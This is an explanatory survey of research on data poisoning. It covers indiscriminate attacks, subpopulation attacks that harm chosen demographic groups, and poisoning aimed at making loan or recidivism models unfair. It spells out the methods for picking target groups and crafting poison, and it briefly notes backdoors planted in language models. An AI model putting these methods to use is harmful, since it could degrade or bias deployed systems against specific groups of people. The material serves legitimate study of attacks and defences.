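A better attack would need at least about half as much poison to reach the same models. Reaching a different model with the same error rate might take less.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues raised the error to 15–20% with one poisoned picture among 100, but in the MNIST rows, with the full set of 1s and 7s, a similar error took thousands of poisoned pictures. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested the effect of training-set size in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They held the poison at 3% of the training set and found that both the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack grew weaker as the set grew.

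### Why some datasets resist

Size doesn't explain everything, since some datasets resist every known attack and others collapse. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, traced much of the difference to three quantities. All three are measured on the score that the clean classifier gives each example:

- Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
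- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
- Range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poison example could have.

The range matters because it limits how much error the poison can cause. Let L be the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, ε the ratio of poison to clean data, and M the clean classifier's largest possible loss on a permitted example. The clean classifier's loss on the mixture of clean data and poison is at most L + εM. Training picks the classifier with the lowest loss on that mixture, so the poisoned classifier's loss is no higher. Each clean example it misclassifies has a hinge loss of at least 1, so its error rate on clean data cannot exceed L + εM.

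With the hinge loss, M is at most about 1 plus the range. If L is 0.02, ε is 0.03 and the range is 4, the error after poisoning is at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 5, or 17%. If the range is 100, the bound is more than 300% and guarantees nothing.

Separation and spread affect L, since well-separated classes with little spread give a low loss. They also affect how many errors a shifted boundary causes. Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on a simplified classifier that chooses only a direction and a threshold to separate two bell-shaped classes on a line. The attacker puts all the poison, wrongly labeled, at the two ends of the permitted range. If the range is wide enough, the classifier reverses direction and misclassifies nearly every example. Otherwise only the threshold shifts, which changes the classification of few examples if the classes are far apart.

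The next table gives the results of the strongest of four attacks on linear SVMs, again with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Enron is a collection of emails for spam filtering, and Adult is a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income.

| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
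| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

In Enron, a poison point's score can vary over a range about 100 times the distance between the classes, compared with about 4 times in MNIST 1–7. Dogfish has a better ratio of class separation to spread than MNIST 4–9 but was slightly easier to poison, probably because its range of possible poison scores is much wider.

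A low error on clean data does not protect a model from poisoning. When the researchers filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attack was as damaging as before. Adult, by contrast, is a hard task on which poison adds little further error. However, Adult's ratios come only from correctly classified test examples. When the ratios were computed on all the test data, they tracked the total error after the attack but not the increase in error.

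Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they tested just seven datasets, several of them related. But they have some evidence that the link is causal. When they gradually changed one factor in MNIST 1–7 and held the other fixed, the vulnerability changed gradually too. They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from a series of increasingly good neural networks. Better features raised both ratios and reduced the damage, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage.

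### Neural networks trained from scratch

The 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues uses a second neural network to make the poison by altering clean images while keeping their labels. The attacker updates this network once to raise the victim's validation loss, then gives the victim 20 training steps on the mixture of clean and poisoned images, and repeats. Each attacker update approximately solves the same kind of equation as the optimality-condition method. Because one network makes all the poison at once, the running time doesn't grow with the budget. Lu and colleagues then trained the victim again from scratch on the clean images and the finished poison.

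They compared this with plain label flips, using poison equal to 3% of the clean data in both cases. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Points lost to label flips | Points lost to optimised poison | Computing time for optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
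| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 hours |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 hours |

Optimised poison did more damage in every comparison. The damage was less than twice as large for logistic regression but about 35 times as large for ResNet-18, whose error roughly doubled. The ratio means little for the MNIST convolutional network, because 0.01 points is a single test image. The earlier back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours against that network and raised its error by 0.09 points.

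The label flips in this comparison were crude, though. Lu and colleagues replaced each label y with 10 − y, which leaves every 5 unchanged and gives each 0 a label that doesn't exist. They also report that the MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points when there were as many flipped images as clean ones. The stated rule can't explain such a small loss, because half the 3s would be labeled 7 and half the 7s labeled 3, and no learner could tell which label was right. Random wrong labels could explain it, since the right label would still be the most common one for each digit.

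Scattered label flips do so little damage because a flexible model can treat each kind of image separately, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones nearly everywhere. The attacker in the parking-notice example avoids this by concentrating the wrong labels on one kind of email. A similar attack on one recognisable style of digit might degrade a network by more than 1.11 points, though Lu and colleagues didn't try it. Subpopulation attacks concentrate poison in a similar way.

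An attacker can also use optimisation to choose which labels to flip, as ALFA does. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, report that a method by Paudice and colleagues multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. These are two-class tasks, and the figures compare the attack with clean training, so they don't show whether optimised label flips do more damage than optimised images at an equal budget.

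The attacker in the table knew the victim's model. Poison computed for the MNIST convolutional network also worked on the other two models. The fully connected network lost 1.47 points and logistic regression lost 3.22. Logistic regression lost less, 2.79 points, to the poison computed for it, so the attack that produced that poison was not the best possible. Poison computed for either of the two simpler models reduced the other models' scores by at most 0.62 points.

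Editing a network's parameters directly is a much easier way to ruin it than poisoning its training data. Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on the MNIST convolutional network. Poisoning changed the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while a direct edit of at most 50%, chosen to do harm, lowered it by almost 25 points.

A small share of poison can't produce some harmful parameters. Retraining stops at parameters w only if the gradients of the clean data and the poison cancel there. In logistic regression, the gradient of a single example can oppose the clean gradient along w by at most about 0.28, however extreme the example is. If the clean gradient along w averages 0.014, the poison must amount to at least 0.014/0.28, or 5%, of the clean data. Least-squares regression has no such limit if the attacker can use any values, so any positive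 share of poison is enough. When Lu and colleagues used directly edited parameters as targets, their poison did more damage than earlier attacks, so the 2022 figures shouldn't be taken as the maximum possible damage.

### Recent results and large models

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the effect of random label flips on three older types of model: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They used 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. With 5% of the labels wrong, the linear models lost between 1.9 and 5.2 points. With 20% wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 points on MNIST and 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, and the SVM lost 5.0 and 6.0. The random forest never lost more than 0.8 points.

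The study ran each setting once and tested on 2,000 images, so half a percentage point is ten images, and the random forest's losses may be mostly chance. The SVM even lost more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the labels wrong than with 20%. The pattern still matches the older results, with scattered wrong labels hurting linear models more than flexible ones.

Khan and Abusaqer also planted backdoors, and the random forest was no safer from these than the other models. They stamped a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelled them. The forest then assigned the attacker's class to every stamped MNIST test image from outside that class, and to 99% of those from Fashion-MNIST, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in deep networks, which have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without losing much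 accuracy on clean ones.

The evidence for general degradation comes from models much smaller than today's large ones. The largest model attacked in the 2022 experiments was ResNet-18, and Lu and colleagues found that deeper networks and larger datasets still took a lot of computation to attack. Poisoning a fixed percentage of the data also requires far more text at scale, since 3% of a ten-trillion-word training set is 300 billion words.

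Researchers have shown narrower harm in large language models. Khan and Abusaqer cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which a fairly small share of poison could make larger models highly susceptible to harmful behaviour. In 2025, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes.

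## How can poison harm one group and leave the rest of the model intact?

The attacker adds wrongly labelled examples that resemble only members of the chosen group, as in the attack with parking notices. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues generalised this method in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and tested it on census records, faces, photographs of objects and film reviews. In their most damaging case, about 144 poisoned images lowered accuracy on one group of CIFAR-10 photographs by 74 points.

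### Defining the group and the damage

The attacker defines the group with a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 for any input in the group and 0 for any other. For the attack on Welsh email, F(x) is 1 if the email x is in Welsh. Let D be the honest training data, P the poison, and A(D) the classifier that the learning algorithm A produces from D. Then

target damage = E[ 1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

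collateral damage = E[ 1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ].

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and E is the average over future examples x with true label y. Each formula is therefore the error rate after the attack minus the error rate before it. Suppose a test set has 50 Welsh emails and 950 others. If the attack raises the number of errors on Welsh mail from 2 to 27, the target damage is 50 percentage points. If it also raises the number of errors on the other mail from 19 to 38, the collateral damage is 2 points.

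Targeted and indiscriminate attacks are the two extremes of this definition. An attack is targeted if F returns 1 for a single input, and indiscriminate if F returns 1 for every input, since no inputs then have to stay unaffected. Unlike a backdoor, a subpopulation attack needs no trigger.

Jagielski and colleagues measure both kinds of damage on unseen test examples. They point out that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had made a model misclassify particular pictures of green cars, but had not checked whether other green cars were affected. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of how susceptible different models are to poisoning, describes the target as a distribution instead of a set of known points.

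### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs auxiliary data, which is a second dataset from the same source as the victim's, and enough computing power to train a surrogate model. Public datasets often make good auxiliary data. The attacker doesn't see the real training set or the victim's parameters, and can only add examples.

Jagielski and colleagues call this a black-box attack, which slightly understates what the attacker knew. Two of the researchers, Severi and Oprea, call it grey-box in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (2021), because in most of the experiments the attacker knew the victim's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers, and used it to find groups. When the attacker found the groups with a different architecture, the attack still worked but did less damage.

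The attacker also has to control the labels. Oprea and Severi (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, list this among the attack's limitations.

### Choosing a group

Poison cannot harm a group in isolation if its members are scattered among similar examples outside the group, because any change that misclassifies the members will also misclassify their neighbours. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat the choice of group as part of the attack, and offer two ways to choose one.

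FeatureMatch selects everyone with given values of certain features or annotations. For example, F(x) could be 1 for every census record in which race is "Black" and sex is "male". The victim's model need not have access to the annotations. In the face experiments, the attacker chose groups by race and age, although the model's only input was pixels.

ClusterMatch finds groups automatically:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the auxiliary data.
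2. The attacker runs each auxiliary example through the surrogate and records the numbers that its last internal layer produces. Examples that the network treats alike have similar numbers.
3. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces these to a few numbers per example (10 in the CIFAR-10 experiments).
4. The K-means algorithm sorts the examples into clusters, usually 100. It places 100 centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.
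5. The attacker picks one cluster. F(x) is 1 for any input whose nearest centre is the one for that cluster.

The attack does more damage when the attacker clusters the output of an internal layer instead of raw pixels. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the five most damaged clusters lost an average of 12.3 points with clusters based on the last layer's output and 7.3 points with clusters based on raw pixels.

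The clusters ClusterMatch targets may not match any group the attacker cares about. Some of the face clusters mostly fit a recognisable theme, such as older white men. The method suits an attacker who doesn't mind which group is harmed, or who can look through a hundred clusters for one close to the intended victims.

### Making the poison

The simplest method is label flipping. The attacker finds the most common label in the group, chooses a different one, and adds group members from the auxiliary data to the training set with that wrong label. The poisoning rate α is the number of poison examples divided by the number of group members in the honest training set. The experiments used rates of 0.5, 1 and 2. Even at a rate of 2, the poison for a group that makes up 0.5% of the honest training set equals only 1% of that set.

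The other two methods start from a flipped example and adjust its features. They use the relation from the optimality-condition attack, in which moving a poison point by dx moves the parameters by −H⁻¹G dx. Let v be the gradient of the group's loss with respect to the parameters. The group's loss then changes by

−vᵀH⁻¹G dx,

so the attacker moves the poison in the direction that makes this as large as possible. A formula that estimates how a change in one training example affects the loss elsewhere is called an influence function. Koh and Liang introduced influence functions as a way to make poison in 2017, and Jagielski and colleagues applied their method to whole groups.

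Most of the computation goes into H⁻¹. Gradient optimisation replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀG dx. This amounts to assuming that the victim responds to the altered poison with a single plain step of gradient descent. Both methods need continuous features, so the researchers tried them only on UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the model predicts gender.

The attacked model was VGG-16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The developer retrained only the last layer on the faces in one version and all layers, which is called fine-tuning, in the other. The table gives the target damage in points, averaged over ten groups.

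| Victim | Poison rate | Label flipping | Gradient optimisation | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 23.8 |
| Last layer retrained | 1 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 38.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 2 | 12.2 | 20.6 | 35.2 |
| All layers retrained | 0.5 | 13.4 | 13.1 | not completed |
| All layers retrained | 1 | 23.5 | 18.2 | not completed |
| All layers retrained | 2 | 31.8 | 18.5 | not completed |

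For the last-layer model, influence functions did by far the most damage but took 5.4 hours per attack, compared with 40 seconds for gradient optimisation. For the fine-tuned model, an influence-function attack would have taken more than a day, and gradient optimisation did worse than plain label flipping. Jagielski and colleagues link this failure to other evidence that influence functions become unreliable on deep networks. The formula describes a small shift around the current parameters, and retraining every layer probably moves them much further.

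### How much damage the attack did

Most of the experiments used ClusterMatch and label flipping. The datasets were UTKFace, CIFAR-10, UCI Adult (census data on income) and IMDB (film reviews). BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, classified the reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the results at a poison rate of 1, with damage in points.

| Dataset and victim | Overall clean accuracy | Average size of the five worst-hit groups | Their average target damage | Their average collateral damage | Damage to the single worst-hit group |
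|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 37.5 |
| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 22.2 |
| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 | 50.0 |
| IMDB, last block retrained | 89.3% | 160 | 16.2 | −0.25 | 22.0 |
| IMDB, all layers retrained | 91.3% | 164 | 14.9 | 0.05 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 121 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 17.0 |
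| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with all layers retrained | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 | 73.8 |

The sizes are numbers of honest group members in the training set, so at this rate they also give the approximate number of poison examples. The original paper is confusing here because its text sometimes treats the sizes as counts of poison at every rate. Severi and Oprea's notes describe them as average subpopulation sizes. The slides by Oprea and Severi (2021), in *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, give separate "attack sizes" that fit this reading: 181 for CIFAR-10 at a rate of 1, and 95 for UTKFace at a rate of 2, where the group size is 47.8. The CIFAR-10 group that lost 73.8 points had 144 members, so the attack took about 144 images, well under 1% of the training set, and not the 126 mentioned in the paper's introduction. The model classified almost every test image in this group correctly before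 the attack and 26% afterwards.

Doubling the amount of poison increased the damage much more in some cases than in others. For the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model, the average damage to the five worst-hit groups rose only from 61.6 to 62.7 points. For the UTKFace model with a retrained last layer, it rose from 13.2 to 33.5 points.

The fine-tuned image models were easier to attack than the simpler ones, even though they were more accurate on clean data. Oprea and Severi suggest this may be because a model with greater capacity can learn an exception for one group without affecting the rest. But they caution in their notes that other factors changed too, and at a poisoning rate of 1 the attack harmed the two IMDB models about equally.

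A typical group suffered much less than these worst cases. On the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model at a rate of 2, the ten clusters on which the model was least confident lost 10.8 points on average, while the ten on which it was most confident lost 21.8. The researchers had expected low-confidence groups to be easier targets, and on the small CIFAR-10 network they were, losing 4.6 points while high-confidence groups lost 0.8. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in UCI Adult still differ widely in susceptibility under attacks stronger than label flipping.

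Some of the worst-case figures are also partly due to luck. The researchers ranked the groups by the damage they measured on the test set, so groups that happened to do badly on a few test examples ranked highest. The worst-hit UTKFace cluster lost 22.2 points at the lower two poison rates and 55.6 at the highest. These drops are two ninths and five ninths, consistent with a group of only nine test images. Luck can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because clusters there average about a hundred test images.

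An attack that raises the error rate outside the target group only slightly can still cause more new errors there than inside the group, because the group is small. Suppose the group makes up 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. At the fine-tuned model's average rates, the attack causes about 62 extra errors inside the group and about 129 outside it, even though an image in the group is nearly fifty times as likely to be newly misclassified. Some of the errors outside the group may come from ordinary variation between training runs, which would also explain why one IMDB model became slightly more accurate outside the attacked groups.

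*(A)iSpy* (2026) found less collateral damage on larger models, but under a different threat model. The attacker is malware inside the training system, which flips the labels of one cluster during the last two passes over the data. Collateral damage never exceeded 0.7 points in tests that included ImageNet and ViT-Base, a larger image network. An outsider who contributes data has no such control over when the model trains on the poison.

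### Annotated groups and a worked case

FeatureMatch usually did less damage than ClusterMatch. On UCI Adult at a poison rate of 1, FeatureMatch's five worst-hit groups lost 21 points on average, compared with 34.3 for ClusterMatch. On UTKFace with a retrained last layer, the two methods did about equal damage at that rate, but when the rate was 2, ClusterMatch's clusters lost 33.5 points and FeatureMatch's annotated groups lost 19.2.

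Jagielski, Hand and Oprea gave exact poison counts for UCI Adult in a shorter 2019 workshop paper, also titled *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They balanced the two income classes and split the original training data in half, which gave the victim and the attacker 7,841 records each. The victim's model was a network with ten hidden units. Adding 78 poison records, equal to just under 1% of the victim's training set, cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 7.7% on a cluster with 47 members in that set. On another cluster, with 30 members, 10 poison records cut accuracy from 100% to 63.6%.

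For a named group, consider Black women in UCI Adult whose education ended with a high-school diploma. The filter function is

F(x) = 1(race = Black and sex = female and education = high-school graduate).

The attacker collects every matching record in the auxiliary data. Most of these women earn less than $50,000, so the attacker adds matching records to the training set, labelled as earning more. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim's training set has 60 honest records from the group, 54 labelled as lower income and 6 as higher. At a poison rate of 1, the attacker adds 60 records with the higher label, so the group now has 54 lower labels and 66 higher ones.

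A model that used only race, sex and education would now predict the higher income for the whole group. The real model also uses features such as occupation and working hours, and learns what they imply from thousands of correctly labelled people outside the group. This probably explains why the damage was only partial. Oprea and Severi report that accuracy on the women in the group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, a target damage of 14.7 points. For the most vulnerable groups of this kind in the workshop paper, average collateral was about 1 point.

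The UTKFace results were less even. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on people over 60 listed in the dataset as Latino or Middle Eastern, and by 15.2 points on white people aged 30 to 45. The drop for the older group was exactly 40 points at all three poison rates, which suggests that the test set had very few such faces. Still, an attack on a group defined by race and age can only generalise if the network, though trained to predict gender, can also pick up differences related to race and age from the pixels.

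### Clusters as a help to targeted attacks

An attacker targeting a fixed list of inputs can also change more of their predictions by choosing inputs from the same cluster. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, a clean-label targeted attack, using 500 poison images (1% of CIFAR-10's training set) and 30 targets at a time. When the targets came from one cluster, the model misclassified an average of 13.4% of them over 24 trials, and 95.1% in the attacker's best trial. When the targets were random images from one class, it misclassified 7.2% on average and 30.0% in the best trial.

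They also used influence functions to attack sets of 30 dog photographs with a single poisoned image. The five most successful attacks on clusters made the model misclassify 60% of the targets on average, compared with 24% for random sets. A successful attack took about 30 minutes on a cluster and about 45 minutes on a random set.

### A limit on defences

For some learners, no algorithm that sees only the poisoned training data can reliably undo a subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting with two labels. The data fall into k non-overlapping groups, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to. It gives each group the label that most of that group's training examples carry, ignoring the labels in other groups. The researchers call such a learner locally dependent.

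Their theorem states that, for any training set of n examples from such data, an attacker can find a set of at most n/k poison examples that leaves every locally dependent learner with less than a 50% chance of returning its original classifier.

The proof starts with the smallest of the k groups, which has at most n/k of the n examples. The attacker copies each example in that group and flips the label on the copy, so the group now has equally many examples with each label. The same attack would have produced the same training set if the honest labels had been the flipped ones, so no learner can tell from the data which half is honest. Labels from other groups don't help, because the learner ignores them.

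Strictly, the copies only tie the vote, although the proof treats the decision as reversed. Reversing it would take one more wrong label, so the attacker may need one more example than the theorem allows.

The attack gets cheaper if one group is rare. Let w be the smallest group's share of the population. Fewer than 2wn poison examples are then enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2), according to the theorem. With 1,000 examples, five groups and a smallest group of 1%, the general bound allows up to 200 poison examples, but about 20 are enough with a probability of over 99%. (The standard inequality behind this step gives exp(−wn/3), so the printed guarantee is a little too strong in general, but it does hold in this example.)

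This applies to real models to the extent that they resemble locally dependent learners. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman showing that several common methods do, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples. Feldman conjectured that neural networks do too.

The researchers give two reasons why these attacks may do less harm in practice than the theorem implies. First, real learners don't always classify each group using only that group's data. Many groups resisted the attack, and none fell to 0% accuracy even with twice as much poison as honest data. What the model learned about other people gave the Black women in the census example some protection. Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences. A developer with a diverse, carefully labelled validation set could notice that accuracy on one group had collapsed,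 but would have to know which groups to check.

### Four defences in practice

Jagielski and colleagues tested two defences designed for indiscriminate attacks, TRIM and SEVER, and two designed for backdoors, activation clustering and spectral signatures. All four try to find suspicious training examples and remove them or limit their effect.

The defences TRIM and SEVER had mixed results on UTKFace with a retrained last layer. At a poison rate of 2, four of the worst-hit groups lost an average of 33 points without a defence, 12 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER. TRIM removed all the damage to one group, which had lost 48 points, but increased the damage to another from 24 points to 26.

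These averages overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers chose groups that had suffered high damage without a defence, and any retraining would probably have reduced it somewhat. Across all groups, TRIM led to more damage than undefended training in 37% to 42% of cases, depending on the poison rate, and less in 36% to 50%. TRIM keeps the examples that the model fits best. If the poison has already changed the model's predictions for most of a group, the group's clean examples look like outliers, and TRIM discards them instead of the poison.

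The defences against backdoors did no better. Activation clustering detected the poison in one case, but it also flagged a quarter of the training set, and target damage did not fall. Oprea and Severi conclude that no defence they tried consistently reduced target damage without increasing collateral damage.

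## Which groups are easiest to harm, and can poison make a model unfair?

The easiest groups to harm are those that a model can misclassify without making many new errors on everyone else. A group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it are much weaker predictors of how easy it is to harm. Poison can also make a model unfair. Under one common definition of fairness, a model trained to be fair is easier to poison.

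### How much poison different groups need

Jagielski and colleagues mostly used label flipping, so some of the groups that withstood their attack might not withstand a stronger one. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans used a stronger one, the model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues. For each group, they recorded the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean training data, that made a linear SVM misclassify half the group. This amount depended heavily on the target model. For one group, the attack took 87 poison points with one target and 647 with another that fitted the clean data less well.

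They first generated 1,430 datasets with two features each, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and left out groups that the clean model already got half wrong, leaving 12,317 groups to attack. When a straight boundary separated the classes poorly, nearly every group was easy to harm. In one such dataset, the hardest group to harm needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. In a well-separated dataset, the amount needed ranged from just over 5% for the easiest group to just under 36% for the hardest.

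Rose and colleagues then checked four properties that might predict the difference. The group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it and the clean model's loss on it did not predict it. The loss gap did. This is the loss on the clean data of a model that errs on the group, minus the clean model's loss on the same data. Suppose two groups lie equally far from the boundary, one at the edge of the data and the other surrounded by correctly classified neighbours. A slight tilt of the boundary may misclassify only the first group. Any straight boundary that misclassifies the second group also misclassifies its neighbours, so training on their clean labels pushes the boundary back.

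The correlation is partly built in, because the lower bound that Suya and colleagues proved for their attack grows with the same loss gap. Still, the correlation means a developer with clean data could estimate which groups are most exposed.

Describing these groups in ordinary terms is harder. On the UCI Adult census data, the loss gap again predicted how much poison was needed to attack 2,736 groups defined by up to three features. Two of these groups were female clerical workers who differed only in recorded relationship status. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but the attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 records) for those listed as "not in family" and 2% (roughly 300) for those listed as "unmarried". Among some groups of similar size, low earners were easier to attack if more people with the same features had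 high incomes, since those honest labels already help the attacker. But the amount of poison needed still varied widely among groups with similar shares of high earners.

### Larger models and small groups

A linear SVM cannot bend its boundary around a surrounded group, but a large neural network can. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues ran 1,626 label-flipping experiments to find out whether this makes larger models easier to harm. They used three datasets:

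- UCI Adult, with logistic regression and neural networks of several sizes.
- CivilComments, a collection of internet comments that four language models of the BERT family sorted into toxic and non-toxic.
- CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from which three ResNets, with 11 to 45 million parameters, predicted gender.

The attacker flipped labels already in the training set. With half of a group's labels flipped, the average target damage was 82% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult and 27% higher on CivilComments, with no difference on CelebA. With two thirds flipped, it was 89% higher on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA.

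The smallest groups did not follow this pattern. They lost only about 4 points on average on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, and a larger model made little difference. The attack badly harmed the largest groups on every model. Model size mattered mainly for groups of intermediate size. For example, on a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated "Buddhist", the smallest BERT model lost 2 points and a medium-sized one lost 82.

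Damage rose with group size in these experiments, which seems to contradict Rose and colleagues. This is partly because Gupta and colleagues set the amount of poison relative to the group, while Rose and colleagues measured it against the whole training set. Flipping two thirds of the labels meant about 209 flips in the group of 314, which lost 48 points on average across the models, and about 3,694 flips in a group of 5,541, which lost 79. The results for medium-sized groups also come mostly from CivilComments, because CelebA had only nine groups in total.

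### Unfairness and error are different things

Fairness researchers usually compare how a model treats two groups. Let ŷ = 1 mean a favourable decision, such as granting a loan, and y = 1 mean that the person deserves it.

Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) holds if both groups get the favourable decision at the same rate. The statistical parity difference is

|P(ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(ŷ = 1 | group B)|.

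A model satisfies equalised odds if each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate, both among people who deserve one and among people who don't. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps in these rates between groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires equal rates only among people who deserve a favourable decision.

The table gives an invented example with 100 loan applicants in each group, before and after two different attacks.

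| | Clean model | After attack 1 | After attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: creditworthy applicants approved | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Group A: other applicants approved | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Group B: creditworthy applicants approved | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Group B: other applicants approved | 12 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Statistical parity difference | 12 points | 40 points | 0 |
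| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 30 points | 0 |
| Error rate in each group | 20% | 22% | 50% |

The clean model satisfies equalised odds but not statistical parity, because more people in group A are creditworthy. Attack 1 makes the model very unfair but adds only 2 points of error in each group, so a developer who checked accuracy by group would hardly notice. Attack 2 makes the model useless to everyone, although it is perfectly fair by both measures.

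A subpopulation attack can even narrow a gap between groups. In the census example, the attacker trained the model to predict high incomes for Black women with low incomes. These wrong predictions raise the group's error, but if a lender used them to approve loans, more of the group's members would get loans.

### Attacks that aim at unfairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted the gradient attack on the support vector machine to this goal. They kept the bilevel problem and changed only the validation labels. The attacker labels every validation example from the disadvantaged group as favourable and every one from the advantaged group as unfavourable, regardless of the true labels, and then maximises the loss. The poisoned model therefore learns to predict unfavourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group and favourable ones for the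 advantaged group.

They tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of more than 6,000 offenders in Florida used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. As they added poison, unfairness grew steadily and accuracy fell more modestly, though they plotted these results without giving exact figures. Poison computed on a surrogate behaved similarly until it exceeded about 20%, when accuracy became erratic and sometimes dropped sharply. An ordinary attack on accuracy changed the fairness measures far less. On the synthetic data, the fairness attack even made the model refuse a smaller share of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group. The gap still widened because the model approved many more undeserving people in the other group.

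*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed two more methods. The first uses influence functions to maximise the ordinary loss plus λ times the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the boundary. A larger λ makes the attack target fairness more and accuracy less. The second, the anchoring attack, needs no gradient. The attacker picks a rejected member of the advantaged group and adds near-copies with a favourable label, then picks an accepted member of the disadvantaged group and adds near-copies with an unfavourable label. The attacker can choose these people at random, or choose those with the most similar neighbours to affect more predictions.

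Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, extended the idea to a whole population. Their attacker wants a model that ignores everything except group membership, accepting all of group A and rejecting all of group B. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Estimate which group's poison would now widen the disparity more.
3. Take people from that group whose prediction does not yet follow group membership, and add copies with the label that does.

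The attacker uses only the surrogate's predictions, so the surrogate can be a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour model, neither of which has a useful gradient. Chan and Tong also proved that, with unlimited poison of a suitable kind, a naive Bayes classifier (which treats the features as independent within each class) ends up deciding by group alone.

The next table shows their results for logistic regression, with gender as the protected attribute and as many poison examples as clean ones. The anchoring attack is the random version, with the most unfair result chosen from 100 attempts. All changes are in percentage points.

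| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
| German credit | Chan and Tong | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Drug use | Anchoring | −14.5 | +38.5 | +43.9 |
| Drug use | Chan and Tong | −24.4 | +78.7 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS | Anchoring | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| COMPAS | Chan and Tong | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

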